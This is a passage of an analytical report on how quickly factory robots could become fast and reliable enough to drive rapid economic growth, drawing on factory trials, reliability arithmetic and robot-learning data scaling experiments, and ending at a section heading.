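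The trial would probably count as a pilot deployment on Epoch's scale. It also fits Binder's view that factory work is easier than general dexterity. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo with five-fingered hands, running an earlier Google model, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time.

### What factories have recorded

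The longest public factory record comes from Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over 11 months, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, eventually working a ten-hour shift every weekday.

Figure set three targets. The robot had to complete a cycle of three parts every 84 seconds, load all three correctly more than 99% of the time, and need no human help during a shift. As Assembly Magazine points out, Figure did not say how well the robots met these targets.

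The totals allow a rough estimate of speed. Loading 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is 72 parts an hour or, at three parts per cycle, one cycle every 150 seconds. That is 56% of the target pace. The robot may have been faster, because the running time could include tests and waiting for the rest of the line.

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often, because the parts for three directions of movement and their electronics have to fit into a tight space that gets hot. More dexterous hands could therefore make robots less reliable, as well as requiring more gearboxes. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that the newer robot will put parts in order for the Spartanburg line.

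The chief brand officer of UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, puts its Walker S2 humanoid at 30% to 50% of human productivity, and only for certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The estimate appears in Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* (2026), an article that draws on the Financial Times. A company selling robots has little reason to understate their output, so the estimate is unlikely to be too low. The article suggests that manufacturers buy such robots mainly to gain experience before their competitors do.

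### How many workers a robot replaces

A full-time worker works about 2,080 hours a year, before holidays. A robot that runs 20 hours a day works 7,300 hours, but at a quarter of human speed it does only 1,825 hours' worth of work, or about 0.9 of a worker-equivalent. In general,

worker-equivalents = hours per day × 365 × speed ÷ 2,080

where speed is a fraction of human speed. The table applies this to robots working 20 hours a day. DYNA Robotics makes a robot that folds napkins and towels for commercial laundries.

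| Robot and task | Speed compared with a person | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, using a key | 20% | 0.7 |
| Figure, sorting packages | 25% | 0.9 |
| UBTech, stacking boxes | 30–50% | 1.1–1.8 |
| DYNA, folding napkins | 60% | 2.1 |
| Amazon, picking warehouse goods | about 100% | 3.5 |

To replace four workers, a robot would have to work at full human speed for 95% of the hours in a year. Amazon's arm comes fairly close, but it is a fixed machine in an area without people. Walking robots also have to recharge. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, so they would need battery swaps or a power cable to work a 20-hour day.

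UBTech's figure may already allow for longer working hours. If so, each Walker S2 replaces only 0.3 to 0.5 of a worker. The BMW robots' regular schedule was 2,600 hours a year, and they worked at 56% of the pace needed for the 84-second cycle. If a worker would have kept to that cycle, each robot position did about 0.7 of a worker's job.

A robot that replaces 0.9 of a worker instead of four costs more than four times as much per unit of work. Binder expects a $30,000 robot to pay for itself in six weeks, but that would take about six and a half months if the robot worked at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day.

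Growth would slow by much less. In the straight-line approximation to Binder's model, the economy's doubling time would rise from 10.5 months to just under 12, or to nearly 16 if the robot cost $100,000.

Going from a quarter of human speed to full speed takes two doublings. Davidson and Hadshar guess in Forethought's newsletter that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If speed improved at that rate, robots would match human speed in two to eight years. Google's latest improvement was 20% to 30%, and quadrupling a robot's speed would take another five to eight improvements of that size.

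### How much help robots need

Suppose a robot works at human speed, handling 600 items an hour, and a person needs one minute to fix each failure. At 95% success, the robot fails 30 times an hour and needs half of a person's time. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 100 minutes and needs 1% of a person's time.

The amount of human labour needed for each worker the robot replaces is

u = n × f × m ÷ 60

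where n is the number of items a person handles in an hour, f is the share of attempts that fail and m is the number of minutes needed to fix each failure. The speed of the robot does not affect u. A robot at quarter speed fails a quarter as often per hour, but it also does only a quarter as much work.

As with tasks that robots cannot do at all, output can rise to at most 1/u times its original level before people run out:

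| Success rate | Help needed, 1 minute per failure | Help needed, 2 minutes per failure | Maximum output, 1 minute per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 person | 2 people | no increase |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| 96% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 times |

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and needs two minutes of help per failure saves no labour. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99.9% turns a doubling of output into a hundredfold rise, so the last few percentage points matter far more than a viewer would guess from a demonstration video.

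Failures matter less when a task takes much longer than fixing them. If a job takes a person ten minutes and fixing a failure takes one, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time needs only 0.5% as much human labour as doing the job by hand. But a mistake that nobody notices can waste a lot of labour however long the task is. One wrong bracket that stops a line of 100 people for a minute wastes 100 minutes of labour.

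Small failure rates also compound over the many steps of assembly. If a product needs 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 37% of products come out without a mistake. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 90% do. A factory with less reliable robots would need good ways to find and correct errors, or it would scrap much of what it made.

Robots might also fix their own failures. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. If a robot working at 95% success spent ten times as long on each failure as on a normal item, it would lose about a third of its output. That would slow growth, but a shortage of people would no longer stop it. AI that can recognise and correct mistakes could be worth more than AI that makes slightly fewer of them.

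Most robot tests are too short to measure the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability. If a robot succeeds in all of 30 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. It would take roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. Figure's robots completed about 30,000 loading cycles at BMW, easily enough to measure this, but unfortunately the results are missing.

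### Repairs and whether robots can replace themselves

Breakdowns hurt slow robots more than failed tasks do, because the number of breakdowns depends on how long a robot runs rather than how much it produces. Suppose a robot breaks down every 500 hours and a technician needs five hours to repair it. Repairs then take up 1% of the labour the robot saves if it works at human speed, but 4% if it works at a quarter of that speed. If it broke down every 50 hours, the shares would be 10% and 40%.

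Reliability can determine whether robots are able to replace themselves, since each has to earn back its cost before it wears out. A $100,000 robot that does 0.9 of a worker's job earns $36,000 a year at the wage Davidson and Hadshar use. If a human handles 600 items an hour and each robot failure takes a person one minute to fix, the robot earns back its cost in 2.8 years at a 99.9% success rate. At 95%, half of its earnings go to the person helping it, and it needs 5.6 years.

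If the robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, the more reliable version can only just replace itself and the less reliable one cannot. So although the two have the same price and speed, only the more reliable one could support growth without outside money. Electricity, computing and repairs would make both cases worse.

Published models mostly treat reliability as a matter of wear and working hours:

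| Work | Machines wear out | Maintenance or downtime | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | Yes | – | – |
| Forethought | – | Hours allow some time for repairs | – |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Yes, from official data on existing equipment | Yes, through factory hours | – |
| Todd | Three-year robot life | A third of the robot's cost each year | – |
| Denain and Rivière | – | – | – |

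In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives repairs as one reason for his later date, but he does not calculate their effect.

None of these models includes the human labour needed when robots fail at tasks. Binder's model starts from full automation, which excludes jobs that still need people to correct mistakes. Going from 95% to 99.9% success would therefore bring his start date forward without changing the growth rate afterwards. Todd's robots work alongside an ordinary economy, so he would have to add a human helper's wages to their hourly cost. If the helper earned $20 an hour, a full-speed robot with 95% success would cost an extra $10 an hour, far more than the 79 cents an hour he estimates for hardware, maintenance and electricity once robots cost $10,000.

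## Experiments on robot training data and performance

An industrial explosion could start sooner if robots' failure rates kept falling as companies collected more training data. In experiments so far, more varied data has helped most. Robots that learn from more places, objects and tasks cope much better with unfamiliar ones. But adding general data usually reduces failures slowly, and the best success rates, around 99%, come from robots that also trained on the particular task.

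### How a robot learns from examples

A robot foundation model takes in camera images, an instruction such as "fold the towel" and the current position of the robot's arms. It outputs the robot's next movements, often a second or two at a time.

Researchers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from recordings of many tasks to predict the next movement a person or robot made. In post-training, it learns from demonstrations of a particular job on the robot that will do it. Some companies add a practice stage, in which the robot learns from its own successes and failures.

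Two designs are common for robot models. A vision-language-action model starts from a network that already understands images and text. According to NVIDIA, a world-action model starts from a video-generating network and predicts both what will happen next and what the robot should do.

### Where the data come from

Teleoperation records exactly how a real robot moved, but every hour of data requires a robot, a workplace and an operator. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of even a cheap teleoperation station at about $20,000. Fifty people took a year to collect the 350 hours in one public dataset, and all public robot recordings total roughly 20,000 hours.

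People can collect data faster without a robot by doing the job with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera. Xiaomi Robotics trained the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on over 100,000 hours of such recordings.

Video of people using their own hands is even cheaper. One collection, HumanNet, contains a million hours, mostly filmed from the worker's point of view. Another contains 100,000 hours from 14,000 factory workers who wore head cameras. But software has to estimate the hand movements from the images, and a robot's hand can't copy all of them.

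Once someone has built a task in simulation, the simulator can generate any number of variations, but simulated objects may not slip, bend or jam as real ones do.

Robots can also record their own work. The robot maker 1X trains a model to predict the results of a robot's actions, and reports that the model improved with more recordings of robots working on their own. The supply of these recordings grows only as fast as companies deploy robots, so it might contribute little before an industrial explosion and a great deal during one.

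### Data scaling laws

A data scaling law is usually a power law of the form

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of data and D_c is a constant. The exponent α determines how much each doubling of the data helps, because doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−α). An exponent of 0.7 means that each doubling cuts the error by 38%, while an exponent of 0.1 means a cut of only 7%.

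Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. That is 27 times as much if α is 0.7, but ten billion times as much if α is 0.1.

The error L can be the share of attempts that fail, but researchers often use prediction error, which is the average squared difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made. Prediction error rarely falls to zero, because two people may reach for the same cup in different ways and both succeed. It can therefore change very little while the robot gets much better at the task.

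Some researchers instead fit error as a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data, so that each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount. The line eventually predicts an error below zero, so it can only hold over a limited range.

### Variety and repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports an early experiment on what kind of training data helps robots most. The researchers used hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They demonstrated each task about 120 times in each of 32 places, with different objects in every place.

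They then trained robots on different parts of the data and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task without knowing which version of the robot they were watching. A perfect score is 1:

| Places in the training data | Pouring | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

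Each doubling of the number of places cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about a third on the pouring task and by 38% on the mouse task.

Repeating the task in the same places helped much less than adding new places. When trained on about 230 demonstrations of pouring, the robot scored 0.16 if they came from two places and 0.58 if they came from 32. In a separate test with 16 places, the score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, then stopped rising and was 0.73 with 6,400.

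Lin and colleagues then applied what they had learned to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The robots succeeded in about 90% of attempts in new places.

For the mouse task, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would require training data from 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as they had used. A score of 0.99 also isn't the same as succeeding 99% of the time. A company could afford to collect data in a thousand places for one valuable task, but each of these robots had learned only one task, and doing the same for every task in a factory would be much harder.

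### Generalist's 99% success rate

The robotics company Generalist AI trained a model on many tasks at once, using far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes training on 270,000 hours of people's work in homes, warehouses and workplaces.

Generalist varied the amount of pretraining data across versions of the model, then post-trained each version on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16. Generalist fitted the power law above, but the text of its post doesn't give the exponent, so it is hard to say how much another doubling of the data would help.

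In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised the success rate. The best versions reached 99% on some tasks, but they also used over 550 hours of task-specific data. Smaller models stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion parameters kept improving. More data may therefore bring little gain unless companies also pay for larger models, which cost more to run.

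By April 2026, the dataset had grown to over half a million hours. Generalist said that its new model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where GEN-0 managed 64%, after about one hour of robot data for each task. Those averages match the three tasks for which it gave separate figures:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
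| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the data only roughly doubled. Even a 38% cut per doubling, as in the mouse experiment, would explain only a small part of that drop. Most of the gain probably came from Generalist's other changes, which include more computing, practice on the task and corrections from people. GEN-1 is good evidence that robots can master some tasks quickly, but we can learn little from it about the value of more data.

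The model also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help, which would be unlikely if it needed help more often than about once in 600 attempts. It folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist says that other tasks have not reached 99%, and that some need more than 99% to be useful. It also warns that a robot's ability to improvise can be a liability. A factory might not want a robot to invent its own way of handling a dropped part.

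The next model, GEN-1.5, needed even less data for each new task. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, it could copy a short task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. Very brief training on five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83%.

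That is impressive for five minutes of data, but too low for most factory work, because people would have to fix so many failures.

### What robots learn from human video

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested whether video of people could teach a robot to use complex hands. They pretrained a model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video, then taught it five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, using at most 100 robot demonstrations per task.

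The average score, which gives credit for partly finishing a task, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and showed no sign of levelling off. The error in predicting human hand movements fell as well, following

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

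In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues compared models trained on video of people with models trained on recordings of robots, using equal amounts of each, from 100 to 5,000 hours. They post-trained each model on 15 robot tasks and measured its prediction error on 25 others. The error fell steadily from 0.0234 to 0.0204 with more human video but stopped improving with more robot data, even though robot recordings show movements a robot can actually make.

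They think variety explains the difference. Robots usually record scripted tasks at a fixed workstation, while people film themselves in kitchens, workshops and outdoors. People also move more smoothly and pause less.

The same group then measured completed tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, pretrained a model on up to 50,000 hours of human video and gave it 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. In scenes like those in the demonstrations, it succeeded 87% to 89% of the time however much video it had seen. In changed scenes, the video made a large difference:

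| Human video | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 8% |
| 100 hours | 49% | 22% |
| 5,000 hours | 62% | 32% |
| 50,000 hours | 73% | 43% |

A test limited to familiar scenes would have missed the benefit of the video. A company that built a new factory would get the benefit shown in the right-hand columns, but even with 50,000 hours of video, the robot still failed more than half the time when everything changed at once.

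In an earlier version of the experiment, 1,000 hours of human video worked better than 5,000 hours of robot data. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly better in changed scenes. Success again rose faster when extra hours covered new tasks and places than when they added recordings of the same ones.

Tests on a real robot gave similar results. The robot attempted tasks such as folding a towel and tidying a desk, with a new tablecloth or different lighting. It succeeded in one of 40 attempts without video pretraining, and in 27 after pretraining on 50,000 hours of video.

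Video can also replace some robot demonstrations. In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and five demonstrations per task did better than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no video.

Robots did much worse on real tasks when given no demonstrations. Ma and colleagues trained another model on 14,600 hours of robot data and tested it on 20 tasks. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised its success rate from 20% to 30.5%.

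### Weaker results

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting a real robot's wrist position fell by about 20%, but errors in predicting its finger movements did not fall consistently.

The success rate in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% with another. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so either gain could easily be due to chance, though it is somewhat reassuring that both models improved.

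The finger result seems to conflict with NVIDIA's EgoScale, in which robots got better at tasks that need skilled fingers. Both results could be right, because the NVIDIA researchers used over ten times as much human data and tested the robot's work directly. They also found that pretraining on wrist movements alone worked badly. Reaching and carrying may improve early, while fine finger work needs more data or better tracking of people's hands.

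Robot data may still be necessary to get the most from human video. Kareer and colleagues, some of them at Physical Intelligence, found that robots learn more from human video if they have first trained on varied robot data (cited in Yuan and colleagues).

Most existing video has no reliable record of hand movements, so it would help if models could learn from the images alone, but the evidence that they can is mixed. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), pretraining on 15,000 hours of video without movement labels improved results on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks, but the robot still succeeded less than 10% of the time. In a test by Ma and colleagues, a model trained on 1,000 hours of video without labels succeeded in about 13% of attempts with new backgrounds and stopped improving, while another model with labels for only half the video reached 35%.

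In the largest experiment, Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on up to a million hours of human video. The company says the model improves smoothly with every added hour. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue gives the scores on 14 tasks after post-training: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The last tenfold increase added 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the one before. That could be the start of a slowdown, but four data points are too few to tell.

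### Simulation and moving to new robots

These experiments mostly used simulation to test robots, but Generalist found that a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation could also show GEN-1.5 what to do on a real robot, even though the model's pretraining included no simulated data. Engineers could therefore demonstrate some new factory jobs before the factory exists. Generalist gives no separate success rate for this method, and the tasks were short and simple.

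Training can also carry over to a different robot body. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. In EgoScale, pretraining for a hand with 22 joints helped a Unitree G1 with simpler three-fingered hands. If this works widely, manufacturers could keep improving their robots' bodies without collecting all the training data again.

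### How fast errors and failures fall

The next table shows how much each doubling of the data reduced errors or failures, calculated from the first and last results in each experiment:

| Experiment | What fell | Amount of data | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, mouse | Shortfall from a perfect score in new places | 1 to 32 places | 38% |
| Lin and colleagues, pouring | Shortfall from a perfect score in new places | 1 to 32 places | 33% |
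| Zheng and colleagues | Shortfall from a perfect score on trained tasks | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 18% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Error in predicting human movements | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 10% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Failures with new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 hours | 7% |
| DYNA-2 | Shortfall from a perfect score after post-training | 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours | 5% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Failures when everything changed | 100 to 50,000 hours | 3.5% |
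| Yuan and colleagues | Error in predicting a real robot's wrist position | 18 to 1,850 hours | 3% |
| *HumanScale* | Error in predicting robot movements on new tasks | 100 to 5,000 hours | 2.4% |

The rates for prediction error are hard to compare with the others because some of that error would remain even if the robot always succeeded.

Failures fell fastest in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, probably because the robot learned more about its one task from every new place. In the experiments with human video, much of the data was unrelated to the tests.

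If each doubling of video cuts failures by 7%, raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99% would take about five billion times as much video, so nobody will do it that way. General data seems more useful as a starting point, so that robots need only a small amount of practice on each task to reach high success rates.

These rates could also improve. Most of the experiments kept the model's size and the number of robot demonstrations fixed, and companies would increase both. Better training methods help too. Ma and colleagues raised success with new backgrounds from 46% to 62% without adding data. They let the model use its own prediction of what would happen next and made a few other changes.

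### Prediction error and work in a new factory

Prediction error is averaged over a whole recording, and most of a recording is easy to predict, so a model can lower its average error by getting better at the easy parts. Moving an empty hand across a table takes longer than pushing a plug into a socket, but whether the plug goes in depends on the last few millimetres.

Researchers also measure prediction error from situations that a skilled person has reached, but a working robot has to continue from wherever its own last movement left it. A small mistake can put it in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where it is more likely to make another.

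Lin and colleagues found that a training method with lower error can lead to worse robot performance. A less demanding method, which adjusts only a few of a network's parameters, had an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.006 for full training. On a real robot, it scored 0.72, while full training scored 0.90.

In EgoScale, by contrast, prediction error was a good guide to how well the robot worked. This may be because Zheng and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in the amount of training data. A company could reasonably use prediction error to judge whether more data is helping, but it would need real-world tests to choose between two models or decide whether a robot is ready.

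Individual skills can also appear suddenly while the average rises smoothly. According to topicqueue, DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million. Someone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted failure. Forecasts could just as easily be too optimistic, because a steadily rising average could hide one essential task that robots still can't do.

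Average success rates also hide differences between places. The pouring robot succeeded in 85% of attempts across eight new places, but in only two of five attempts in one of them. A factory manager needs to know how well the robot will work in their own building.

Changes to a robot's cameras can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Human video usually comes from a single camera on the head. When Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras to the robot during post-training, one version of their model's success rate with new backgrounds dropped from 46% to 33–34%. The loss was much smaller in another version, and extra training on wrist-camera video recovered part of it.

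Public benchmarks show how much performance can drop in new surroundings. In official leaderboard results cited by Ma and colleagues, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model completed 71% of simulated tasks in familiar scenes and 46% in changed ones. A newer model, GO-3 Nano Preview, fell only from 89% to 81%, so a large drop is not inevitable.

The RoboDojo benchmark is much harder. Xiaomi's model, with its 100,000 hours of training data, succeeded 28% of the time in the standard test of how well robots generalise and 6% when the scene also changed at random. On tasks missing from the post-training data, all 14 models that Ma and colleagues compared succeeded less than 4% of the time. The researchers say that some newer systems do better overall, and that some tasks require memory or arithmetic as well as skilled movement.

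For now, a robot in a new factory would probably need some data from that factory. If each task needed one hour of robot data, as GEN-1's tasks did, 25 people working 40 hours a week could record enough for 1,000 tasks in a week. If harder tasks needed 100 hours each, the same team would take about two years, often longer than it takes to build the factory. The delay would mainly affect the first factory of each design.

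## From data growth to a date for dexterous robots

Robot companies' datasets are growing quickly, but robots' failure rates fall much more slowly as data accumulates. Combining the two rates gives a rough date for when robots could do factory work with little human help. That date depends heavily on the exponent of the data scaling law, and experiments so far support a wide range of exponents. A sufficiently capable AI might also make robots reliable without much more robot data.

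### Calculating a date

The forecast below is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose robots fail in 5% of attempts at the end of 2026, roughly as they did in recent tests of sorting packages and picking brackets, and must fail in only 0.1% before people can leave them alone. Failures then have to fall by a factor of 50. If the failure rate is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, D has to grow by a factor of 50^(1/α). If the data double every T years, the wait in years is

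t = T × log₂(50)/α ≈ 5.64T/α

| Exponent α | Growth in data needed | Data double every six months | Data double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times | 2.8 years (2029) | 5.6 years (2032) |
| 0.5 | 2,500 times | 5.6 years (2032) | 11.3 years (2038) |
| 0.3 | 460,000 times | 9.4 years (2036) | 18.8 years (2045) |

Doubling every six months has a precedent. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the datasets used to train language models have grown at about that pace since the early 2010s. Generalist's robot dataset roughly doubled in five months. But robot companies may struggle to keep doubling their data every six months for nine years, because they have to pay for new recordings, whereas language-model developers could mostly gather existing text.

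The size of today's dataset does not appear in the formula, and it matters only if a company already has more data than it took to reach 95% success. Having ten times that amount would save 3.3 doublings, or 1.7 years at the faster pace. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 would save 3.8 years, as much as starting with about 180 times more data.

Every wait in the table also depends on the starting failure rate. A robot that already succeeds 99% of the time needs only a tenfold cut in failures, which shortens each wait by about 40%.

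### Which exponents the experiments support

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured the relation this calculation needs, between the failure rate and the number of demonstrations. A simulated robot arm put a peg in a hole, stacked thin blocks and rolled a ball to a target. The researchers varied how precise the arm had to be and fitted an exponent for each level of precision. The last column applies the formula above to some of their results:

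| Task | α | Wait if demonstrations double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Peg with a 10 mm gap | 0.72 | 3.9 years |
| Peg with a 5 mm gap | 0.35 | 8 years |
| Peg with a 4 mm gap | 0.19 | 15 years |
| Stacking blocks 20 mm wide | 0.26 | 11 years |
| Stacking blocks 8 mm wide | 0.06 | 47 years |
| Ball to a target of 200 mm radius | 0.50 | 5.6 years |
| Ball to a target of 35 mm radius | 0.07 | 40 years |

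None of the tasks has an exponent close to 1. Exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 look realistic for fairly forgiving tasks, but performance on precise tasks improves much more slowly.

These waits rest on a long extrapolation. Each success rate comes from about 300 simulated attempts, too few to measure a failure rate of 0.1%. The arm also learned each task from scratch, whereas a company would probably start with a pretrained model.

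More data may be the wrong remedy for a precise task. Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, N, rises extremely steeply as the permitted error P approaches a limit c:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m and n are constants. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. Without a camera on the robot's wrist it rose to 3.85 mm, and with clearer demonstrations it fell to 1.27 mm. Those demonstrations came from a program that pushed the peg straight in and failed about half the time with a 5 mm gap, but the researchers kept only its successes. The original program succeeded 98% of the time by making small corrections at the edge of the hole, which the robot found harder to learn from.

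Engineers can also change the parts. Widening the gap from 4 mm to 10 mm would shorten the wait from 15 years to four, which supports Binder's suggestion that factories use guide pins and connectors designed for robots. Many real parts need a much tighter final fit, though, so the guides would have to finish the alignment.

Two other sets of results give very different exponents. The experiments by Lin and colleagues imply an exponent of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the number of training places, not for hours of data.

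General human video helps far less. According to gmagazine, as DYNA-2's training video grew to a million hours, its error in predicting the movements of robots it had never seen fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.071. The robot's scores after practice on each task improved about as slowly. If failures fell at that rate, reaching 99.9% success with general video alone would take about 40 years, even if the amount of video doubled every six months.

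*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robots' performance generally improved as a power law, and faster than performance on language tasks. But the survey finds no established universal exponent. Most tests on real robots have tens or hundreds of attempts, so each exponent is very uncertain.

Failure rates may also have a floor. If worn grippers and damaged parts cause failures in 0.2% of attempts, no amount of training data will reduce the rate to 0.1%.

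The exponent may also change. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several curves to the error of a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. A curve whose exponent changed with the amount of computing predicted the error of larger models two to three times more accurately than an ordinary power law. Robots could therefore reach 99.9% reliability earlier or later than a constant exponent implies.

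### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little data to repeat the progress of language models soon. His paper *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of from remotely controlled robots held about one year of experience. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

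The amount of text alone makes his estimate plausible. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that one of Meta's language models was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read them all.

Goldberg does not expect simulation or internet video to fill the gap soon. He considers simulated grasping too inaccurate. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover precise finger movements from it.

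His remedy is to combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". A neural network might decide where to grip a package, for example, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and a path that avoids obstacles. Engineers can test and replace each part separately. He wants to make robots reliable enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work. In the calculation above, this approach would lower the starting failure rate and provide more data, even if the exponent stayed the same.

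Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. But the company also provides some of his best evidence. Its robots recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Waymo's driverless taxis also collect data while they work. Both companies have people to help when a robot gets stuck.

Goldberg and supporters of scaling agree that learning from data will eventually beat hand-designed methods, but they disagree about when. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to replace factory workers within a few years.

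One good reply from supporters of scaling is that data collection speeds up. A 100,000-fold increase is only 16.6 doublings, which would take about eight years if the data doubled every six months.

People can also record much of the data without robots. NVIDIA has collected a million hours (114 years) of recordings of people working, and released a tenth of them in November 2026. The recordings track the head and hands, so software no longer has to infer every movement from the video, but they still lack data on touch and on the forces a robot's joints would need (O'Shei 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

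Even video without tracked movements may be useful. When DYNA-2's developers added 50,000 hours of unlabelled video to 50,000 hours with movement labels, the model's error on unfamiliar robots fell by 65%, according to gmagazine. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours cut the error by only 16%, so the benefit may shrink as labelled data accumulates. All this video came from cameras people wore, and YouTube clips could be harder to learn from.

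Goldberg's comparison shows how much less data robots have than language models, but it does not establish how much robots need, which may be less than 100,000 years' worth. *Physical AI* reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could work in unfamiliar homes even though 97.6% of the examples in its first stage of training did not come from mobile robots in homes. Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% success on some tasks with about 57 years of data.

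### How long robot fleets would take

Suppose robots recorded everything they did for 20 hours a day. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, and each robot would record 7,300 hours a year. The last column assumes that only one hour in a hundred adds anything new:

| Robots | Time to record 100,000 years of data | Time if 1% of it is new |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 7.5 years | 750 years |
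| 100,000 | 1.2 years | 120 years |
| 1 million | 6 weeks | 12 years |

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and on current trends could have made well over 100,000 in total by the end of 2027. If those robots did varied work, they would close the data gap in about a year.

The 1% figure is made up, but it represents a real problem. Goldberg notes that industry already has robots working around the clock and saves little of their data, partly because they repeat the same welds and paint strokes. *Physical AI* compares such data to repeated text, which stops helping a language model after about four readings. Ambi's data are more useful because the packages vary, but the data cover only a few tasks.

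The exponent can also matter more than the size of the fleet. If robots start with a million hours of useful data, reaching 99.9% success would require 2.5 billion hours with an exponent of 0.5, which a million robots could record in about four months. With an exponent of 0.3, it would require 460 billion hours, which would take the same fleet 63 years to record.

### Why useful fleets need capable robots first

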